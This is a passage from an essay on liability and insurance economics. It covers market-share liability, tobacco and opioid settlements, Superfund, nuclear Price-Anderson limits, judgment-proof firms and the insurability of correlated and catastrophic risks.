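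Market-share liability has hardly spread beyond DES. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found only a handful of reported cases on other products, including a vaccine, a petrol additive and asbestos brake pads. Courts usually require every company's product to be equally dangerous, and most asbestos products were not. A brittle pipe covering, for example, sheds far more fibre than a sealed floor tile. Gifford and Pasicolan (2006), in *Market Share Liability Beyond DES Cases*, would keep that requirement. They would also require that the product be practically impossible to trace to its maker and that courts can measure market shares with reasonable accuracy.

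Rostron, who had represented plaintiffs in gun cases, would let courts adjust each company's share of the damages for how dangerous its product was. If two companies each sold half the brake pads, but one company's pads were three times as dangerous, that company would pay 75%. This is sensible where good test data exist, but it would give each side's experts another number to dispute. Courts have shown little interest. *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, reports only one setback for defendants since its previous edition, in a 2015 New Hampshire decision about a petrol additive in groundwater.

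British judges faced a similar problem with workers who had breathed asbestos at several jobs. In 2002 the House of Lords let mesothelioma victims recover damages from any employer that had negligently added to their risk. Four years later it limited each employer's liability to its own share of the damages. Parliament reversed that limit for mesothelioma within months, so a surviving employer was again liable for the full damages, including the shares of employers that had closed.

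### Tobacco

Smokers knew which brand they had smoked, but from 1954 to the mid-1990s they and their families brought hundreds of suits without collecting any money from the cigarette companies. The companies disputed that smoking had caused the plaintiff's cancer, and also argued that everyone knew the risks and the smoker had chosen to take them. They refused to settle and made each case as expensive as possible. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeal court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case after it had gone to the Supreme Court.

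In 1994 Mississippi tried a different approach by suing the tobacco companies for the money it had spent on treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Other states followed. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, could not be used against a state. The state also did not have to prove what had made any particular patient ill. In the example of the leaking plant, someone who paid for the treatment of all 14 cancers could use statistics to claim for four of them without identifying which four. Internal documents that came out in these years also showed how much the companies had known about nicotine and disease.

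Four states settled separately with the tobacco companies for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which required the companies to pay them an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that. The companies also stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, gave up most sponsorship, closed their joint lobbying and research bodies, and paid for an anti-smoking foundation.

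The yearly payments depend on how many cigarettes each company sells now, so they work much like a tax. The largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack within days, when a pack cost about $2. If a 10% rise in price cuts sales by about 4%, a common estimate, that increase alone would have reduced smoking by around 9%. Because of the higher prices, smokers, who were the victims, paid for most of the settlement, while shareholders who had profited from earlier sales paid much less. Smoking among American adults fell from about 24% in 1998 to about 14% in 2018. It had been falling since the 1960s, and governments raised cigarette taxes and banned indoor smoking in the same period, so the settlement can account for only part of that decline.

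The states could spend the tobacco settlement money as they liked. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 they put about 30% of it into health care, 23% into budget shortfalls, and less than 4% into reducing tobacco use. Several states sold bonds backed by future payments, which gave them a financial interest in continued cigarette sales.

### Opioids

More parties shared the blame for opioid harms. A manufacturer promoted the painkillers, a distributor shipped them, a doctor prescribed them and a pharmacy dispensed them. Many people who became addicted later died from heroin or illegal fentanyl. Users who sued seldom won, partly because defendants blamed them for misusing the drugs.

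States, cities and counties argued instead that the companies had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. Nuisance law traditionally dealt with problems like blocked roads and foul smells. It suited these plaintiffs because they did not have to trace particular pills to particular deaths, and because a court can order whoever created a nuisance to pay for ending it.

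Courts disagreed about whether nuisance law applied to opioid sales. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court reversed the order in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product, which the manufacturer no longer controlled once it was sold. In December 2024, Ohio's supreme court ruled that a state statute barred nuisance claims of this kind, which undercut a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

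Most opioid companies settled before the law became clear, for more than $50 billion in total. The largest agreement, announced in 2021, required three distributors to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and Johnson & Johnson to pay up to $5 billion. The negotiators had learned from the tobacco settlement, so at least 85% of the money from this agreement must go towards addressing the opioid crisis. The agreement came late as a deterrent, because opioid prescriptions had peaked around 2012 and illegal fentanyl was causing most opioid deaths by 2021.

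Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, admitted in 2007 that it had misled doctors about the risk of addiction, and paid about $600 million. Over roughly the next decade its owners, the Sackler family, took some $11 billion out of the company. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Under its plan the Sacklers would pay up to $6 billion, and in return nobody, including victims who had not agreed to the deal, could sue them over opioids. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law did not allow this, since the Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves.

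After the ruling, the parties negotiated a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, including up to $6.5 billion from the Sacklers over 15 years. A bankruptcy judge approved it in November 2025. Victims who reject the deal can still sue the family. The ruling therefore seems to have improved the offer rather than leaving victims with nothing, as the dissenting judges had feared, although it delayed payment by more than a year.

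### Superfund

In the 1940s and 1950s a chemical company buried about 20,000 tons of waste at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. A school and houses later went up on and around the site, and in 1978 the state began moving families out. Congress responded in December 1980 with the Superfund law, which lets the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a dangerous site and recover the cost from those connected with it, including the present owner, the owner at the time of the dumping, companies that sent waste there and some of the companies that hauled it.

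Their liability is strict and retroactive, so it covers even waste that a company dumped legally decades before 1980. And where nobody can separate one company's contamination from another's, it is joint and several. Suppose four companies used a dump that costs $20 million to clean up, and the two largest users are now insolvent:

| Company | Share of the waste | Cost of its own share | What it pays |
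|---|---|---|---|
| A (insolvent) | 40% | $8 million | $0 |
| B (insolvent) | 30% | $6 million | $0 |
| C | 20% | $4 million | $13.3 million |
| D | 10% | $2 million | $6.7 million |

C and D divide the missing $14 million in proportion to their own waste. The EPA could also demand the whole $20 million from D, which would then have to sue C for C's share. In practice, the agency often settles for small sums with very small contributors and sometimes absorbs part of the missing share.

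Retroactive liability raises money for the clean-up without charging taxpayers, and it may persuade companies that obeying today's rules will not protect them later. But it cannot change what a company did in 1960. Joint liability gives a company a reason to check, before using a dump, how it operates and whether its other customers could pay their share. But the company cannot control what those customers did before it arrived.

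Each company also has a strong reason to find others to share the bill, and to sue its insurers. Acton and Dixon found in a 1992 study for RAND that insurers spent 88% of their Superfund claims money on legal and similar costs, much of it on disputes with their own policyholders over whether the policy applied. For very large industrial firms the figure was 21%, because they were paying for clean-ups.

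Clean-up has often taken more than ten years at a single site. By 2024 the EPA had put about 1,800 sites on its national priority list and removed about 460 of them as finished. It had completed the main construction at more than half of the rest. A tax on oil and chemicals paid for sites where nobody else could pay, but Congress let it lapse at the end of 1995 and did not fully restore it until 2022.

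Researchers disagree about what the clean-ups achieved. In the early 1980s the EPA scored sites for danger and listed only those above a cutoff. Greenstone and Gallagher (2008) compared house prices near sites that just made the list with prices near sites that just missed it. By 2000 the difference was indistinguishable from zero, while the average clean-up cost about $43 million. But house prices reflect only the dangers that buyers know about. Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011) studied births in five large states and found that clean-up reduced birth defects by roughly 20% to 25% among babies whose mothers lived within two kilometres of a site, compared with those living two to five kilometres away. Birth defects are rare, so this is a modest number of children per site, but the benefit could easily fail to show up in house prices.

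The effect of clean-up liability on new waste is harder to measure, because federal rules on storing and tracking hazardous waste took effect at about the same time. The best evidence comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Akey and Appel (2021) found that toxic emissions rose afterwards by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control. Liability had therefore been restraining pollution, at least where a solvent parent could be made to pay.

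### The pollution exclusion

From about 1970, standard American liability policies excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental". Billions of dollars in Superfund cleanup costs later depended on what those words meant. Insurers said "sudden" meant quick, so a drum that leaked for twenty years was not covered. Policyholders said it meant unexpected, and state courts reached different conclusions. New Jersey's highest court ruled against the insurers in 1993, partly because insurers had told state regulators that the new wording would not reduce coverage much.

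In the mid-1980s, during a wider crisis in liability insurance, insurers introduced an "absolute" exclusion that removed coverage for almost all pollution from the standard policy. Litigation continued over what counts as a pollutant. Courts have disagreed, for example, about whether the exclusion applies when children are poisoned by lead paint in rented homes.

The exclusion protected insurers from more claims that their premiums had not accounted for, but it also ended their financial interest in how an ordinary factory stores its chemicals. Companies can buy separate pollution cover, and the insurers that sell it inspect facilities and vary their prices, as they did with Michigan's fuel tanks. But many businesses go without it where no law requires it.

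### PFAS and climate change

PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, have turned up in drinking water across the United States. In 2023 3M agreed to pay public water systems between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion, and DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay about $1.2 billion. In 2024 the EPA brought the two best-known PFAS chemicals under Superfund, so an airport that sprayed foam for years because safety rules required it could now face a clean-up bill. Insurers have responded as they did in the 1980s, and many liability policies now exclude PFAS.

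Vermont and New York passed "climate Superfund" laws in 2024. They charge the largest fossil fuel producers for part of the cost of adapting to climate change, in proportion to the emissions from the fuel each company sold in past decades. New York aims to collect $75 billion over 25 years, so a company responsible for 2% of the emissions covered would owe $1.5 billion, or $60 million a year. The laws impose market-share liability by statute, which suits carbon dioxide better than most products because a tonne does the same damage whoever sold the fuel. The federal government sued both states in 2025, arguing that they were trying to regulate emissions far outside their borders. Even if the laws survive, a charge on past sales gives companies no direct reason to sell less fuel next year, unless they expect a later law to count those sales too.

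## Harms larger than the defendant can pay, and government backstops

Johns-Manville and Purdue Pharma went bankrupt owing victims far more than they could pay. A company that could never pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one. Governments have responded by requiring some companies to carry insurance and by promising to cover the largest losses of others.

### The judgment-proof problem

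Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance, cutting expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. The precaution is well worth taking, but the firm can't lose more than the $1 billion it owns. Its own expected loss falls only from $10 million to $5 million, so it would be spending $20 million to save $5 million.

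Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms that treat any liability above their assets as equal to their assets. Under strict liability, the firm in this example would need at least $4 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, $2 billion would be enough, because a careful firm escapes liability altogether. Shavell therefore thought the problem less severe under negligence. But his proof treats care as effort rather than money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds the problem more severe under negligence in a model where care costs money. The example here, which has a single yes-or-no precaution, happens to favour negligence.

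The firm may also run a business that society would be better off without. If the business earns $60 million a year before the costs of care and expected harm, society loses $10 million a year even with the precaution, because those costs total $70 million. But the firm skips the precaution and counts only $10 million of risk, so it expects a $50 million profit.

Like the poorer plant owner in the earlier example, such a firm has little reason to buy liability insurance. Without the precaution, full cover would cost at least $100 million a year and would protect the firm from an expected loss of only $10 million.

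### Do companies behave this way?

A large company can protect its assets by leaving dangerous work to small companies. If a chemical takes twenty years to make workers ill, a small contractor may have closed long before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this idea on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980. In a book chapter on the same work, they link the liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky trades. Small firms enter a trade for many reasons, though, so counting new ones does not establish that larger companies had passed dangerous work to them.

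Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied accidental releases of pollution as American states adopted strict liability for hazardous waste. After allowing for the possibility that a state's pollution record influenced its choice of law, they found that releases became rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, but their numbers had not necessarily grown.

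Evidence about parent companies is more direct. The 1998 Supreme Court decision on subsidiaries' clean-up costs changed the law only in some regions, because courts elsewhere already protected parents. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants where the law changed with plants elsewhere, including others owned by the same parent. Where the law changed, toxic emissions rose by the 5% to 9% mentioned earlier, and plants made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. Output and employment hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the rise in emissions.

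The extra pollution came mostly from financially weak subsidiaries. This is consistent with the judgment-proof argument, since a parent benefits from protection from liability only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Investors seem to have understood the stakes too, as shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a study of chemical companies in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. I put less weight on this figure because companies may add layers above plants that already polluted heavily.

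Firms also become more careless as their assets run out. NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy* describes Michael Ohlrogge's study of about 350 bankrupt firms that discharged waste into public waters. As the firms approached bankruptcy, their rate of excessive pollution rose by 50% and their rate of serious violations by 80%. Both rates fell back after the firms filed. Ohlrogge's explanation is that shareholders, who have little left to lose, control a failing firm until it files, and that creditors, who still hope to be repaid, have more influence afterwards.

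Ohlrogge's other study concerns a 2009 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The court held that Apex Oil still had to clean up its old contamination after going through bankruptcy. Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy leave less money for lenders. Firms operating only in those three states then cut toxic releases on their own sites by 12% to 30%, and many of their lenders added stricter terms on waste to their loans.

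*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) also found that the Apex case raised borrowing costs and reduced pollution among firms close to bankruptcy. Discussing that study, Laura Starks questioned its starting date of July 2008, which fell just before a deep recession and a federal push on hazardous waste. Ohlrogge's study is less open to this objection because it focuses on one court's region, but the recession did not hit every region equally.

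### The Texas two-step

Some large, solvent companies have tried to use bankruptcy to settle mass claims. Texas law lets a company divide into two and choose how to split its assets and debts between them. In a "Texas two-step", one new company takes the business, and the other takes the lawsuits and a promise of money from the corporate group. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which stops the suits while the business carries on.

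Georgia-Pacific used this method for its asbestos claims in 2017, through a company called Bestwall. Johnson & Johnson followed in October 2021, when about 38,000 people were suing over cancers they blamed on its talcum powder. Its new company, LTL Management, could draw on about $61.5 billion from the group. In January 2023 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ordered the bankruptcy dismissed because LTL, with access to that much money, was not in financial distress.

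LTL filed for bankruptcy again within hours after the dismissal took effect, with a weaker promise of funding, and a judge dismissed that case too. Johnson & Johnson's third attempt, through another subsidiary in Texas, failed in March 2025. The judge found flaws in the claimants' vote. He also objected that the plan would have protected other companies from claims by people who had not agreed to it. The Supreme Court had objected to similar protection in Purdue's case.

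The Fourth Circuit has been more tolerant. In August 2025 it let Bestwall's bankruptcy continue, nearly eight years after the filing. The result can therefore depend on where a company files. The Third Circuit's reasoning is also awkward because a subsidiary may find it easier to show financial distress if its parent promises it less money.

Supporters of the two-step argue that bankruptcy pays claimants more evenly than juries do and keeps money for people who fall ill later. That may be true of a plan that claimants accept. But years of delay benefit the company even if it eventually pays in full, and some claimants will die before they are paid.

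### Making someone able to pay

The simplest remedy is to bar firms without enough assets from dangerous trades. Shavell objects that this excludes too many firms. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but the chance is so small that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who has less than that but would be willing to pay the $100,000.

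Compulsory insurance would let that owner operate and pay. It could also lead the $1 billion firm to take the precaution, because doing so would cut its premium by $50 million. But this works only if the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution. If the insurer can't check, the firm no longer has its own $1 billion at stake and may take less care than it would uninsured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that an insurance requirement, like an asset requirement, can keep out some firms that should be operating.

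A Texas law that took effect in 2001 made oil and gas producers buy cover for environmental costs they might not be able to pay. Many used bonds, under which another company promises to pay if the producer does not. The price depended on the producer's finances and safety record, so the riskiest firms had the most to gain by improving.

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small producers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the change, while large producers' violations did not. This is the pattern to expect if small producers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage, since large producers already had enough assets to pay for most of it. Many small producers cut output, and those with the worst records left the industry. The study behind these findings, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), reports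 that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and its environmental cost may have exceeded its value.

Producers complained about the expense. In 2003 supporters of a bill to relax the bonding requirement told the Texas House Research Organization that many small firms could not find bonds at a reasonable price. A high price may mean that a producer is too risky, in which case the requirement is working, or that too few companies sell bonds.

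Owners can also sell a liability before it falls due. Plugging an exhausted oil or gas well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than those that had not been sold, and small buyers had especially poor records. Some of these sales have a more benign reason, since small firms have lower costs and can keep an old well producing for longer.

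### Shareholders, near misses and regulators

In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay whatever a corporation's victims could not recover from it, in proportion to their holdings. If a firm worth $1 billion caused a $10 billion disaster, a person with $1,000 of its shares would owe $9,000. Investors would pay less for shares in a dangerous company, so managers who cared about the share price would want to take precautions. California had a proportional rule like this until 1931.

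Critics reply that victims would have to collect from thousands of scattered shareholders, some of them abroad, and that risky shares would end up with people who could not pay. Making parent companies liable avoids most of this difficulty, because a parent is easy to find and can control its subsidiary. Akey and Appel also cite an argument by Easterbrook and Fischel that the main benefits of limited liability, such as letting small investors spread their money without watching every company, don't apply to parents.

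Courts could instead charge for the disaster before it happens, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents with the same cause. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed this for AI developers. Suppose the $1 billion firm also has a one in ten chance each year of a $10 million accident, and the precaution would halve that chance too. Punitive damages of $900 million for each small accident would cost the firm an average of $90 million a year. This equals the expected cost of the damage from the disaster that the firm couldn't pay for (1% of $9 billion). The precaution would then be worth about $50 million a year to the firm.

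American courts could hardly make such an award, because the punitive damages would be 90 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Paying it would also leave the firm with less than $100 million, so it would have even less to lose from the disaster itself. Some disasters also happen without any small accidents beforehand.

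A regulator that knows about the $20 million precaution can require it, regardless of how much money the firm has. But a firm that obeys still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it would keep running the business that earns $60 million and costs society $70 million. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since managers may fear prison even when their company has no assets left to lose, but he notes that such penalties are expensive for society to impose.

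### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors without a limit on what they might owe. In 2024 it extended the scheme to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for harm to the public from an accident at a large reactor:

| Part of the harm | Who pays |
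|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurers |
| Next $15 billion | All operators, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $750 million | All operators, through a 5% surcharge |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise |

The private policy covers a whole site, however many reactors it has. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the Three Mile Island accident, and no accident has yet used up the private cover.

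Operators pay into the next layer only after an accident. The pool has 95 reactors, including one that has closed. Operators owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor for any one accident, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) requires operators to prove each year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or evidence of sufficient cash flow. If an operator defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence. These safeguards matter because many reactors belong to separate limited liability companies, which the GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined in 2004.

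The operator of a nuclear plant bears all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Operators must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe radioactive release. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was at fault, and insurers don't have to cover every supplier for the same disaster. However, suppliers have less reason to be careful unless their contracts with the operator require it. Ordinary property policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner near the plant has no other cover.

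The shared payments give an operator only a weak financial incentive to be careful. In a $10 billion accident, the private insurers pay $500 million and each of the 95 reactors owes $100 million. A company that owns only the reactor that failed therefore pays 1% of the harm to the public, though it also loses the reactor. Every other operator owes the same amount per reactor for an accident it did not cause. That gives operators a reason to watch each other, which they do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

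### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

Damages from a bigger accident could exceed the limit. Those from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. If a single reactor did $90 billion of harm, Congress or the victims would have to bear about $74 billion. Critics call this a subsidy because operators pay nothing for that part of the risk.

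Estimates of the subsidy that nuclear operators receive from the Price-Anderson Act's cap on their liability vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes revised that to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. If a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of doing $70 billion of harm above the limit, the uncovered risk is worth $700,000 a year. If the chance is one in 3,000, it is worth about $23 million. Dubin and Rothwell worked from the premiums that insurers charged for much smaller losses, so their estimate depends heavily on how they extrapolated from those premiums to disasters. Past claims can't show which estimate is right, because no American accident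 has come near the limit.

These estimates also make an unrealistic comparison, because they assume that operators would pay for everything without the Act. A company with $1 billion in assets could pay only that amount plus whatever insurance it had bought, while the Act's shared pool makes over $16 billion available. Victims of a large accident might well do better under the Act than under ordinary liability, even though the Act limits the operator's liability.

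The subsidy is easier to see for reactors below 100 megawatts, which do not join the pool. Their operators must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of private cover, and the federal government pays the rest up to $560 million. The required amount rises with the reactor's power and the number of people living nearby, so the formula takes some account of risk. But one design by the company NuScale puts six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Such a plant would produce 462 megawatts, and a single policy of up to $74 million would cover all six reactors.

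Contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites pay nothing for harm to the public, because the department covers their entire liability. The government relies on penalties instead. It can fine contractors for breaking safety rules and prosecute their employees and directors for breaking them deliberately.

### Vaccines, oil spills, rockets and terrorism

Other American schemes also divide large losses between companies and a public or shared fund, but differ in how much of its own risk each company still has to pay for.

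| Scheme | Pays first | Pays next | Does a company's cost rise with its own risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | Fund financed by a tax on doses | Manufacturer, in a few cases | Hardly |
| Oil spills | Spiller, up to a limit | Fund financed mainly by a tax on oil | Yes, up to the limit |
| Space launches | Launch company's insurer | Federal government, up to a ceiling | Yes, in the insured part |
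| Terrorism | Property or liability insurer | Federal government, with the insurer paying a share | Yes, in the insurer's part |

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market, and officials feared shortages. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault programme for people injured by childhood vaccines. They apply to a special court, which can award them compensation without proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards. Each dose is taxed 75 cents for every disease it protects against, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law also bars lawsuits claiming that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

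The vaccine tax is the same for a safe vaccine as for a riskier one against the same disease, so it gives a manufacturer no reason to make its vaccine safer. Regulators have to provide that pressure instead. A good argument for this arrangement is that charging manufacturers for every injury could reduce the supply of vaccines, which also protect people who have not been vaccinated.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The act made spillers strictly liable up to a limit and required them to show that they could pay at least part of that amount. A fund, financed mainly by a tax of a few cents a barrel, can pay for damage above the limit. A spiller loses the limit if it was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, which preserves some of the incentive to prevent spills that a fixed limit removes.

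The limits can still be very low. When the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the limit on liability for a spill from an offshore well was $75 million in damages plus the cost of removing the oil. BP waived that limit and eventually paid more than $60 billion. The most that the law required any offshore operator to show it could pay was $150 million. A small company drilling the same well could have met that requirement, caused the same spill and gone bankrupt after paying for a tiny fraction of the damage.

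The scheme for space launches, created in 1988, ties the amount of insurance a company must buy to the danger of the launch. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss that the launch might cause to the public, ignoring losses with less than a one in ten million chance. The company must insure against that loss, up to $500 million. The government promises, at no charge, to cover claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress votes the money. A company that flies a more dangerous route may have to buy more insurance, so it still pays for much of the risk it can control.

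Standard commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001 (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Insurers then began to exclude it, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer it again and agreed to share the losses. Each insurer now bears a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. Once losses across the industry pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay its $200 million deductible and 20% of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the remaining $400 million.

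Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, the government can recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country, so the owner of a warehouse in Nebraska may help pay for a skyscraper in Manhattan. The deductible still gives an insurer a reason to limit how many neighbouring towers it covers. An upfront charge that varied with location would price more of the risk. It could influence where companies build and how well they protect their buildings, though it would do little to deter terrorists.

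The terrorism scheme expires at the end of 2027. By late September 2026 the House and Senate had each approved a seven-year extension, but *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the two versions still differed on key thresholds. Those thresholds matter for safety as well as the federal budget, because a lower deductible would leave insurers with less of their own money at risk.

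## New, correlated and catastrophic risks in insurance markets

Insurance can make a plant safer only while an insurer is willing to cover it. Insurers hesitate over technologies with no record of losses and over risks that could hit many customers at once, and they have sometimes stopped offering a whole type of cover within months. When they withdraw, their inspections and discounts end too.

### What makes a risk insurable

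The actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for an insurable risk in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Losses should happen by chance, and often enough for an insurer to estimate how common they are. The average loss should be moderate, and the largest possible loss should not ruin the insurer. Moral hazard should be limited. Buyers must be able to afford the premium and accept the limits on cover, and the policy must be legal and compatible with public policy. A power reactor in 1957 failed at least two of these criteria, because insurers had no record of reactor losses and the worst accident could have bankrupted any single insurer.

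Insurers can bear losses that their customers can't because they pool them. Suppose an insurer sells n similar policies, and the yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of s. If the correlation between any two policies is r, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is:

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

The table gives this as a percentage of s.

| Policies sold | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
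|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 32% |

If losses on different policies are uncorrelated, an insurer can make its average loss per policy as predictable as it likes by selling more policies. If losses on any two policies have a correlation (r) of 0.1, selling a hundred times as many barely helps, because the standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below √r, or about 32%, of the standard deviation for a single policy.

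Insurers need capital to pay claims in bad years. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, expects claims of $10,000 per policy. To hold capital equal to three standard deviations of its total claims, it needs about $30 million if losses are independent and about $940 million if the correlation between each pair of policies' losses is 0.1. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, each premium rises by about $300 in the first case and $9,400 in the second. The correlation nearly doubles the premium, although the customer's expected loss is the same.

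Even that may be too little capital. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that a single event hits all 10,000 customers about once in a thousand years and costs $10 billion. The insurer's premiums and capital would cover only about a tenth of the loss. To avoid this shortfall, the insurer can cap each policy, exclude the shared event or buy reinsurance from a company whose other risks are unconnected to it.

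For some risks, average past losses are a poor guide to future losses because rare, very large losses make up most of the expected cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) analysed 99 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities. The chance of a loss of at least S dollars was roughly proportional to 1/S^0.7, so losses ten times as large were only about five times as rare. Each tenfold range of loss sizes therefore added about twice as much to the expected cost as the range below it. This pattern must end at some loss size, since no accident can do infinite damage, but an insurer that caps what its policies pay doesn't need to know that size.

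### Disputed probabilities

Underwriters also charge more when experts disagree about a probability. In a survey reported by Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros in 1993, underwriters priced hypothetical risks such as earthquake damage. When both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain, they commonly wanted about 50% more than for a well-understood risk with the same average probability and loss. They had no money at stake, so their real quotes might differ.

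Insurers' caution can be sensible when experts disagree about a risk. Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of a $1 million accident at 1% and half put it at 3%. An insurer with one policy can use the average of 2%. An insurer with 10,000 policies will face either about 100 claims a year or about 300, and selling more policies won't help, because the same mistake affects them all. Competition makes the problem worse, since the insurer with the most optimistic estimate offers the lowest price and attracts the most customers.

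### Aircraft and satellites

Lloyd's underwriters wrote one of the first aviation policies in 1911 but stopped writing them a year later, after bad weather at a flying display caused several crashes. Insurers offered aviation cover again after the First World War, with low policy limits, but many lost money. They had few aircraft to pool, and the risk depended heavily on the pilot. In the early 1920s American insurers had Underwriters Laboratories inspect aircraft and register pilots, until a 1926 law gave that work to the federal government.

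In 1928 Reed Chambers, a wartime fighter pilot, helped found the United States Aircraft Insurance Group, in which several insurers shared each policy. The group had people who understood flying judge applicants and investigate crashes. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made the largest claims easier to predict by limiting an airline's liability to about $8,300 per passenger on international flights. As air travel grew, there were also enough flights and accidents for insurers to base premiums on past losses.

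Satellite insurers have never had many cases to learn from. In 1965 underwriters covered the first commercial communications satellite, Early Bird, but only for damage before launch and harm to other people, and cover for failed launches came later. By the early 1980s competition had pushed the price of launch cover below 10% of a satellite's value.

In February 1984 a space shuttle released two satellites, Westar 6 and Palapa B2, whose rocket motors failed and left them in useless orbits. Both had the same type of motor, so the losses were correlated. Insurers paid about $180 million, then helped pay for another shuttle crew to retrieve the satellites, which they resold. More failures followed in 1985, and premiums rose to 20% or more of the insured value. Satellite underwriters still rely heavily on engineers, who study each design and look for components with a poor record.

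### Nuclear reactors

In 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a group of insurance executives whether private companies could insure reactors. They concluded that companies could do so only through pools, according to Paulding's *Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance*. While an ordinary insurer spreads its capital over many risks, the nuclear pools spread a few very large risks over many insurers, as American Nuclear Insurers, the current liability pool, explains.

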